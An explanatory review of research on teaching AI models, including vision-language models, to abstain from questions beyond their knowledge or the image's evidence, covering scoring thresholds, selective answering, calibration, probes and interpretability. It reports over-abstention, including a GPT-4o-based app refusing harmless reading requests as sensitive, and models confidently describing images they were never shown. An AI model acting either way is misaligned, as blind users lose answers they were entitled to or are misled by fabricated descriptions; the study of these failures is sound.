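# Teaching AI models to decline questions beyond what they know or can see

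## Two reasons to decline a question, and when declining pays

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. People use these models to read menus and medicine labels, extract figures from scanned invoices and ask what an X-ray shows. Like other language models, they can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers therefore try to teach them *abstention*, which means withholding an answer when the model lacks the knowledge or evidence to give a good one. However, a model that declines too readily also withholds answers it would have got right.

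### From pixels to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design at textbook length. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers mix in information from the other squares, and the resulting vectors are called visual tokens. A component called the projector then converts them into the format that the language model uses for its text tokens, which are words and word fragments. Most current large models use a projector in this way, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on trimming visual tokens to save computation. The image and the question enter the language model as one sequence.

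From there on the process is ordinary text generation. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and starts again. For an image v and a question q, the probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | v, q) = p(y₁ | v, q) × p(y₂ | v, q, y₁) × p(y₃ | v, q, y₁, y₂) × …

Nothing in this loop checks whether the image supports the answer. The token probabilities add up to one at every step, so the model always produces some token, and "I don't know" is another string with its own probability. A model declines only if training has made declining more likely than answering.

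Standard training does little to bring that about. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that the training data pair every question with an image that belongs to it, so training never corrects what the model does when the image is missing or wrong. They also prove that the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, may be nearly the same for a model that looks at the image and one that ignores it. The gap in loss between the best possible model of each kind equals I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A when the question Q is already known. For "What colour is the banana?" the gap is close to zero, since "yellow" is nearly always right. For 46% of the questions across the ten domains they tested, from chest radiographs to video frames, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without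 the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of the time questions about images in 20 categories, but left out the images. On average, the models described details of the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time.

### One photograph, three questions

A photograph shows a small brick railway station with its name on a board and a clock over the door at ten past four. The photographer stood on the platform, facing the building. Someone asks a model three questions about the photograph.

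- *What time does the clock show?* The answer is in the picture, and a competent model can read it off.
- *In what year did the station open?* The name board identifies the station, so a local historian could answer at once. A model can do so only if it picked up the date in training.
- *Is a train waiting behind the photographer?* The picture does not settle this, and no amount of knowledge about railways would help.

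The question about the opening year can lie beyond the model's *intrinsic boundary*, the limit set by what it knows from training and what it can make out in an image. The question about the train lies beyond the *extrinsic boundary*, the limit set by what the input shows. Both terms come from *Drawing the Line* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). No model can answer a question beyond the extrinsic boundary, but the intrinsic boundary differs from model to model. For example, if the clock takes up only a few pixels, only some models may be able to read it. A better model or a reference book would supply the opening year, but answering the question about the train would require another photograph.

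We should expect a model to have gaps in its knowledge even if its training data is flawless. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) analyses arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer because they follow no pattern. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained on that text, with no further training, should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The opening year of a minor station is plausibly this sort of fact. Models make few errors about capital cities, which appear in the text many times.

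A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows or can see. If someone asks how to disable the alarm in the station's ticket office, the model may have all the information it needs but give a *safety refusal*, because its developers trained it not to help with burglary. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines "abstention" broadly enough to include such refusals. In its framework, a system checks whether the query has an answer, whether the model is confident enough in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. Only the first two checks concern knowledge and evidence. You often can't tell from a reply which check led to it, since a model might say "I can't help with that" in response to a dangerous request or a question about a clock it can't read.

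### Four outcomes and two rates

A question put to a model can end in four ways:

- a correct answer;
- a wrong answer;
- a *warranted abstention*, where the model declines a question that it would have got wrong or that the input cannot settle;
- an *over-abstention*, where the model declines a question that it would have answered correctly.

Both kinds of abstention look the same in a model's output. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find out what the model would have said, for instance by asking the same question again without letting it decline. Many studies use a cruder measure. The over-conservativeness score in the survey by Wen and colleagues is the share of answerable questions that the model declines. This includes questions it would have answered wrongly, so the score overstates how many correct answers are lost.

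Ahmed and colleagues count the same way. They trained ten models, some of them several times, to decline when the image is blank or belongs to another question. Before the training, the models treated such images as the right ones in 45% to 88% of responses; afterwards, they did so in 3% to 18%. One of the models, trained four times with only the random seed changed, then declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the right image. This sevenfold spread suggests that it is hard to set in advance how often a model will decline such questions after training.

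This research repeatedly uses two rates. *Accuracy* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions, N_c/N. *Refusal rate* is the number of abstentions divided by the number of all questions, N_r/N. The share of wrong answers is therefore 1 − accuracy − refusal rate. Abstaining can never raise accuracy, because declined questions still count in the denominator. But the share of correct answers among the questions a model does answer usually rises when the model declines the questions where its guesses are least reliable.

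### The threshold

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and take away λ points for a wrong answer. Let p be the model's *confidence*, its probability of being correct. The expected score from answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, which means

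p > λ/(1 + λ).

With no penalty, the threshold is 0. A penalty of 1 puts it at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces this reasoning to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 on the "reject option", which lets a classifier leave an input unclassified. Kalai and colleagues show that partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. If a wrong answer scores 0 and declining earns three quarters of a point, a test-taker should answer when more than 75% sure, as under a penalty of 3.

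At λ = 0, the expected score from answering is p. Declining scores zero, so a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it answers, and a model with no chance loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. Most prominent benchmarks grade this way.

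To see what the threshold does, suppose a model faces 100 questions and its confidence is accurate, so answers it rates at 80% are right 80% of the time. It is 95% sure on 40 of the questions, 80% sure on 20, 60% sure on 20, and 20% sure on the last 20. If it answers everything, it gets 38 + 16 + 12 + 4 = 70 right and 30 wrong.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost | Score | Score if it answers everything |
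|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 66 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 52 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 24 | 16 | 36 | −20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 28 | 32 | 20 | −200 |

Declining the 20 questions the model is least sure about avoids 16 errors and loses 4 correct answers. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 also drops the questions on which the model is 80% sure, which avoids only 4 more errors and loses 16 more correct answers. That makes sense only if one error does more harm than four correct answers do good, which might be true when reading a medicine label but hardly when naming a flower in a holiday photograph. From the top of the table to the bottom, accuracy over all questions falls from 70% to 38%, while the share of the model's given answers that are correct rises from 70% to 95%.

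Real models show the same conflict. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without images. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers did not agree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, and correct answers from 71% to 61%. Losing 10 points of accuracy to avoid 19 points of error is worthwhile whenever λ is above roughly 0.53, but it lowers the model's score on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

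### What the rule takes for granted

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that the scoring rule gives a model an incentive to decline when it is unsure, but does not ensure that it knows its true chance of success. Misjudging that chance can greatly lower the score when the penalty is high. Suppose the model in the table is right on only 85% of the 40 questions it rates at 95%. At λ = 9 it scores 34 − 54 = −20 on them, so it would have done better to decline them all. Kalai and colleagues observed this in practice. When they stated the scoring rule in the prompt, all four leading models they tested scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the models abstained more as the penalty rose.

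Smaller models may not respond to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Because these models responded much more to the wording of the offer than to the penalty for an error, a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is weighing its chances of being right.

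Better confidence estimates also reduce the number of correct answers a model gives up by abstaining. A model that could tell exactly which of its answers were wrong would avoid all 30 errors in the example and lose no correct answers. Terven and colleagues took a small step in that direction by training an add-on to judge answers proposed by the language model Qwen3-14B. They compared it with the model's own adjusted estimate of whether it was right. On trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the system answered 30.9% of questions with the add-on and 20.2% with the model's own estimate, while the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the add-on scored worse than a system that always abstains.

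### Three kinds of training

An add-on of this kind leaves the answering model unchanged, but most other methods train the model itself in one of three ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it further on examples of the desired response, such as "I don't know" after a question beyond its knowledge. *Preference optimization* trains it on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely than the worse one. *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Wen and colleagues, who reviewed experiments on text-only models, report that fine-tuning on examples of abstention teaches models to abstain but can cause over-abstention. They also report that preference optimization can reduce this over-abstention, unless the preference data favour declining.

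## VizWiz and selective visual question answering: abstaining by a confidence threshold

The oldest way to make a system abstain is to filter the model's answers without changing them. The model produces an answer, the filter estimates how likely it is to be correct, and the user sees the answer only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Researchers who applied this idea to images often had in mind a blind person who photographs something and asks what it is.

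### Photographs their owners could not check

In May 2011 a research team released VizWiz, a phone app for blind people. Users took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it and received an answer from crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) or other sources. Over four years they asked 72,205 questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned part of this collection into a public dataset, starting with the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them. Crowd workers transcribed the recordings so that nobody could recognise a voice, and reviewers removed pictures that showed faces, addresses or bank cards, which left about 31,000 questions.

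Ten crowd workers then answered each question. They were told to write "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor to answer from and "unanswerable" if the picture did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers gave one of these replies. Blur, bad lighting and fingers over the lens were common causes, and sometimes the object was outside the frame. Workers answered "unsuitable image" to "What type of pills are these?" and "unanswerable" to "When is the expiration date?" *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) later sorted such flaws into blur, too much light, too little light, obstruction, framing and rotation.

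Earlier datasets had few unanswerable questions, because their makers used good pictures from the web and usually had sighted people write the questions. Models trained on one of these datasets, VQA 2.0, scored about 14% on VizWiz. When Gurari and colleagues trained the same models on VizWiz itself, the models got about 80% of the unanswerable questions right, since "unanswerable" was now one of the answers they could pick. They still scored below 30% on the largest group of other questions, which called for neither a number nor a yes or no.

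A wrong answer is more harmful to these users than to most people. Someone with a visual impairment probably can't check it, as Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*. For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI description tools. More than half rarely or never had a sighted person verify what the tool told them about a product, and 45% relied mostly on AI to read medication labels. One respondent's tool had confused canned pears with canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband was severely allergic.

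### Risk, coverage and effective reliability

Whitehead and colleagues turned this concern into a measurable task. In their system, a selection function assigns each proposed answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system abstains if this is below a threshold γ. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = errors among the questions answered / questions answered

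Coverage is therefore 1 minus the refusal rate. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model answered 60 at a threshold of 0.75 and got 6 of them wrong, so its coverage was 60% and its risk 10%. Risk is an average over all the questions the model answers, so it is usually well below the highest chance of error the threshold allows on a single question, which here is 25%.

Lowering γ raises coverage and normally raises risk too, so two systems that differ in both are awkward to compare. Whitehead and colleagues defined *effective reliability*, written Φ_c, for such comparisons. It is the average score per question under the scoring rule already introduced, except that the penalty for a completely wrong answer is c instead of λ, and a partly right answer earns partial credit. The partial credit comes from VQA v2, the dataset they used, which has ten human answers per question. A reply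 that matches at least four of them earns full credit, and one that matches fewer earns less. A system that abstained exactly when the model was wrong would have an effective reliability equal to the model's accuracy, however large c was.

### Training a selector

The simplest selection function, which Whitehead and colleagues call MaxProb, uses the probability that the model gives its top answer. It needs no extra training, but it works poorly on questions with several good answers. If a photograph shows fine weather, the model may divide its probability between "sunny", "clear" and "nice", so none looks certain. Calibration, which rescales the model's output scores using held-out data, partly fixes this problem. Semantic entropy, a later measure, avoids it by grouping answers with the same meaning.

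Their third option, the Selector, is a small neural network trained to predict whether the model's answer is right. The researchers froze the answering model and ran it on 86,138 questions outside its training set. For each question, the Selector received the model's internal vectors for the image, the question, the two combined and the answer. Its training target was the graded accuracy score the answer had earned. In a test on separate data, a Selector trained this way reached 12.9% coverage at 1% risk, compared with 6.5% for one trained only to classify answers as right or wrong. A version given only the image could not answer any questions at that risk.

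CLIP-ViL, the strongest of the four models tested, had 70% accuracy on 106,338 test questions. The table's last column gives effective reliability as points per 100 questions.

| Selection function | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 5% risk | Coverage at 20% risk | Φ_c at c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.8% | 34.1% | 82.3% | 2.8 |
| Calibration | 12.4% | 36.0% | 82.5% | 5.3 |
| Selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 82.7% | 8.0 |
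| Perfect abstention | 65.7% | 71.9% | 87.5% | 70.0 |

The Selector more than doubles coverage at 1% risk but makes almost no difference at 20%, so it is useful mainly where errors have serious consequences. Even with the Selector, the system gives only about 15.5 correct answers per 100 questions at 1% risk, whereas the model would get about 70 right if it answered every question. Keeping errors that rare means withholding nearly four fifths of its correct answers. But if an error subtracted 100 times as many points as a correct answer adds, answering everything would be far worse, with a score of −2,163.

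A more accurate model does not always abstain better. When both models relied on MaxProb, ViLBERT, at 67.5% accuracy, covered slightly more questions at 1% risk than the more accurate CLIP-ViL. The coverage figures also assume a threshold that hits the target risk exactly, but a developer has to set the threshold in advance on other data. When Whitehead and colleagues did this with another model and its Selector, a target of 1% risk led to an actual risk of 1.22%.

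### Gathering evidence before giving up

Withholding this many correct answers makes a cautious system hard to use. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, found the same problem in newer models that generate their answers as text. With risk limited to 10%, a plain confidence threshold let BLIP2 answer 3.8% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires common sense and outside knowledge. The threshold withheld 94% of BLIP2's correct answers.

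Their alternative, ReCoVERR, treats a low-confidence answer as a hypothesis to check. For example, BLIP2 correctly answered that a floor had tiles in two colours, but with low confidence. Asked directly which colours the tiles were, it replied "red and white" with high confidence, and that settles the original question. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model answers. If its confidence clears the threshold, the system returns the answer.
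2. Otherwise a language model rewrites the question and answer as a statement, and other vision tools list objects and describe regions of the image.
3. GPT-3.5 writes ten further questions about the image, and the vision-language model answers them.
4. The system keeps an answer as evidence if the model's confidence in it is at least 1 − r, where r is the permitted risk, and if the answer bears on the statement. To test the latter, a language model compares how probable the statement is given the evidence and given its negation. The two must differ by at least 0.2.
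5. If the collected evidence makes the statement at least 90% probable, the system gives the original answer. If not, it asks more questions, and after ten rounds it abstains.

The table compares a plain threshold (left of each arrow) with ReCoVERR (right) on 1,075 questions.

| Model and risk limit | Coverage | Share of correct answers given | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, 10% | 3.8% → 26.0% | 6.0% → 37.1% | 6.1% → 14.3% |
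| BLIP2, 20% | 24.1% → 47.3% | 34.2% → 61.5% | 14.9% → 21.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 10% | 25.1% → 45.4% | 33.0% → 55.9% | 8.2% → 11.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 20% | 59.3% → 72.7% | 69.9% → 81.9% | 16.5% → 19.5% |

Srinivasan and colleagues write in their abstract that ReCoVERR answers up to 20% more questions without decreasing accuracy. This overstates the result, since risk rose in every row and exceeded the limit in three of the four. Part of the gain came from accepting more risk, because the plain threshold had stayed below the limit. In the last row, ReCoVERR gave about 13 more answers per 100 questions, and about a third of these were wrong. Those extra answers are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

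The method also depends on good confidence estimates for the follow-up answers. When the researchers accepted evidence at 50% confidence instead of 80%, the risk of a calibrated BLIP2 rose from 16% to 28%. Asking up to 100 follow-up questions also takes time. *EVADE* (2026) applies a leaner version of the idea to medical images. The model answers from the whole image, then zooms in on a region it picks and answers again. The system commits to an answer or abstains depending on how well the two views agree.

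### One score for two problems

If an app is 40% confident in its reading of a medicine label, the label may be legible to a better model, or it may face away from the camera. A confidence threshold doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the first calls for a stronger model or a sighted helper and the second for a new photograph. Wen and colleagues' framework avoids this problem by checking answerability and confidence separately.

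A model can also be confident when the image contains no evidence for its answer, as with the colour of a banana in a black-and-white photograph. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) measured how well confidence separates answerable from unanswerable questions. They tested InstructBLIP, one of the models in the ReCoVERR experiments, on 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA, a dataset made by altering images and questions. They reported AUROC, the probability that a random answerable question receives a higher confidence score than a random unanswerable one. Confidence scored 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

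They also masked the object that a question was about. The model's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 for a random mask of the same size, so the model was using the relevant part of the picture. Yet the size of the drop separated the two groups no better than chance, so a model can rely heavily on a picture even when the picture doesn't show enough to answer the question.

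This result comes from one 2023 model, and UNK-VQA also labels questions as unanswerable if they need higher-level knowledge, which makes the boundary between answerable and unanswerable questions less clear. Unanswerable questions may be easier to detect when they are about natural photographs. Gurari and colleagues trained a classifier to detect them from VizWiz images and questions, and it reached an average precision of 72%, compared with roughly 30% for random ranking. Much of the signal came from poor image quality, which a classifier can learn to recognise without understanding the question.

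But a poor image can still contain enough information to answer a question. Garg and colleagues collected 1,859 VizWiz photographs of products that sighted people could identify. GPT-4.1 named 98.5% of the products correctly in clean photographs and 74.9% in photographs that were blurred, badly framed or otherwise flawed. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 90B, an open model, fell from 86.1% to 44.1%. Because people could identify the products, these failures lay beyond each model's intrinsic boundary. It helps users to know which flaw to correct, and one of the survey's respondents said that "you have to tell someone how to fix it."

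### Abstention in current assistants

CLIP-ViL and its contemporaries chose from a fixed list of short answers. Models that write free text have replaced them, and these usually abstain in a sentence within the reply, which makes abstentions harder to count. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), which examined 600 VizWiz questions, classified a reply as an abstention if at least one sentence expressed an inability to answer.

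In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. They judged 549 of the participants' questions to be answerable from the photograph. The app answered 56.6% of these correctly and 6.4% partly, gave false information in response to 22.2%, and abstained on 10.8%. For the rest, it failed for technical reasons or gave an irrelevant reply.

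The 156 requests to read text or graphics were the most revealing. The app abstained on 28, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it produced a confident-sounding reading instead of abstaining. It refused to tell one participant about eye colour, yet transcribed another's letter about salary payments in full. Most of these abstentions were therefore closer to safety refusals than to admissions that the model could not see, and counting them as caution about evidence would be misleading. The sample is small and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the study shows why abstention rates should be broken down by cause.

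Medical images allow a cleaner test because researchers can deliberately remove the evidence. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports an experiment on 200 skin images with the main lesion masked. Asked directly for a diagnosis, MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt told it to describe the image before deciding, its abstention rate rose from 12% to 72%. The experiment included no intact images, so it cannot show how often the second prompt would make the model withhold a correct diagnosis.

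## Self-knowledge experiments: can a model tell what it knows?

The Selector had to learn from thousands of graded examples which answers to trust. If a model already contains a good estimate of how likely its answers are to be correct, a developer only has to find a way to read it. Researchers have mostly looked for such an estimate in language models that answer factual questions without images.

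### The chance of being right, before and after answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied two measures on models built by their employer, Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

*P(True)* is the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. After the model answers a question, a new prompt repeats the question and answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". This takes no training, but without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 50% and poorly calibrated. (Scores are *well calibrated* if answers rated at 70% are right about 70% of the time.) Twenty worked examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, especially for short answers. With these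 aids, answers the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

The models were worse at recognizing when every option was wrong. When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model picked that option too rarely.

*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. To estimate it, Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to the model and trained both on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best estimate the model could learn for it was 20/30, or 67%. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK)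 was very well calibrated.

The table shows how well P(IK) carried over to other tasks. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model can usually answer from those it usually can't.

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
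| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

AUROC measures only whether the scores are in the right order. The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were often far too low, and on LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything. If a developer kept the threshold chosen for trivia, the model would therefore decline many questions on such tasks that it could answer correctly.

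P(IK) reflected information in the prompt as well as knowledge stored in the model. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had included no such articles.

P(IK) contains some information about what a particular model knows, not just how hard a question is. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only A answered correctly and 40.8% on those only B answered correctly. Model B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. These gaps are only about six points, so general difficulty may still account for much of the score.

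### Asking the same question ten times

The labels for P(IK) come from the simplest estimator, the share of correct answers among repeated samples. Suppose we ask a model ten times when the railway station in the earlier photograph opened. It answers 1874 six times, 1847 twice, and 1884 and 1901 once each. If 1874 is right, the model's *sampling accuracy* on this question is 60%, so it should answer at a penalty of 1 and decline at a penalty of 3.

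Sampling accuracy requires an answer key, so it is mainly used to prepare training data, as in R-Tuning. A high score can also reflect luck rather than knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite (non-prime) number up to 100, which a model picking at random would get right about 75% of the time.

*Semantic entropy* needs no answer key, because it measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

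1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1874" and "It opened in 1874" form one group.
3. The simplest version of the method takes each group's share of the answers, p, and computes the entropy −Σ p ln p.

For the station, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.09. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 2.30 if they all had different meanings. A system can abstain whenever the entropy is above a chosen limit.

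Farquhar and colleagues tested this on six open models and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. But the grouping step can go wrong. One model, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer. It also takes a lot of computation, since each question requires ten extra answers and many comparisons.

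### Reading confidence from a hidden state

A *probe* takes much less compute to run. As a language model reads a question, each of its layers computes a vector, called a *hidden state*, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors to test what information they contain.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then averaged the vectors for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and did the same for the others. With w for the difference between the two averages and m for the point halfway between them, a new question with hidden state h gets the score

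score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average hidden state is (4, 3) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (2.5, 1). A question at (3.5, 3) scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 2.2, so the model will probably answer it correctly. A question at (1, 0.5) scores −1.3, so the model will probably get it wrong.

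The researchers trained probes for six open models on trivia and tested the probes on other subjects. They compared each probe with a classifier that received only a numerical summary of the question's text, and with the confidence the model stated when asked. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on the question's text | Stated confidence |
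|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The text classifier beat the probe on trivia for the five smaller models, but the probe did better on cities and birth years for all six. This suggests that the hidden states contain information about the model's knowledge that the wording of a question does not reveal. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions without being told they could, and those questions had the lowest scores.

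On the maths problems, the trivia probe was no better than chance. A probe trained on the right kind of task may do better. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe trained on programming tasks predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Prompt length is a weak baseline, though, because beating it doesn't rule out that the probe only detects which tasks are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) accounted for question difficulty and found that hidden states from early in the model's reasoning then added little when comparing different questions, but still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

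### Known and unknown names

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a signal affects the answer, researchers change it and see what the model does. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

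x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction in this hidden state. Training keeps the approximation close while making as many strengths as possible zero. The components that remain, called *latents*, often correspond to something a person can name.

Ferrando and colleagues asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They compared how often each latent was active on known and unknown names, and picked the latents that best separated the two across all four categories. One latent was active on names such as LeBron James, and another on the invented player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist.

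They then added a multiple of the "unknown" direction to the smaller model's hidden states as it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined almost all of them. Removing this direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer than usual. Strengthening the "known" latent made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

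The team also found part of the mechanism. Some of the model's components retrieve facts by attending to the name in the question, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for famous names.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

A few months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a simplified copy of the model from interpretable components called features, which resemble latents. They used the copy to work out how the features affect one another, then checked the results by changing features in the original model.

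When a user asks Claude a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the question is "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?", Claude does not recognise the name, so these features stay active and Claude apologises that it cannot find a record of him. If the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

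When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features, Claude named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. When they turned those features down in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the other effects required strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

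The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous and plausible one from his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, which partly suppressed "can't answer". When the researchers inhibited the "known" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. A model asked for the station's opening year could make the same mistake if the name board shows a well-known town.

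A familiarity signal can also err in the other direction, blocking a fact the model knows about an obscure person. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studied the Polish model Bielik, warns that abstaining on unfamiliar names will make a system decline more questions about little-known entities.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Testing models on obscure facts is hard to do at scale because someone has to establish the right answers. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing concepts. Since there is nothing to know about these concepts, any reply that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination.

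Their program invents technical terms by replacing half the words in a real one with words from other terms or with blends. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". The program invents names of events and works by joining a common phrase to a rarer one from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". It then discards everything that appears in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. This left 62,411 concepts. A web search on a sample flagged 4.6% as possibly real, and removing these did not change the findings.

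Six open models hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether a concept exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash showed a wider gap on a smaller set of invented terms, with rates of 6.3% and 41.6%. This suggests that models often have some indication that a concept is unfamiliar but don't act on it when the question assumes the concept exists.

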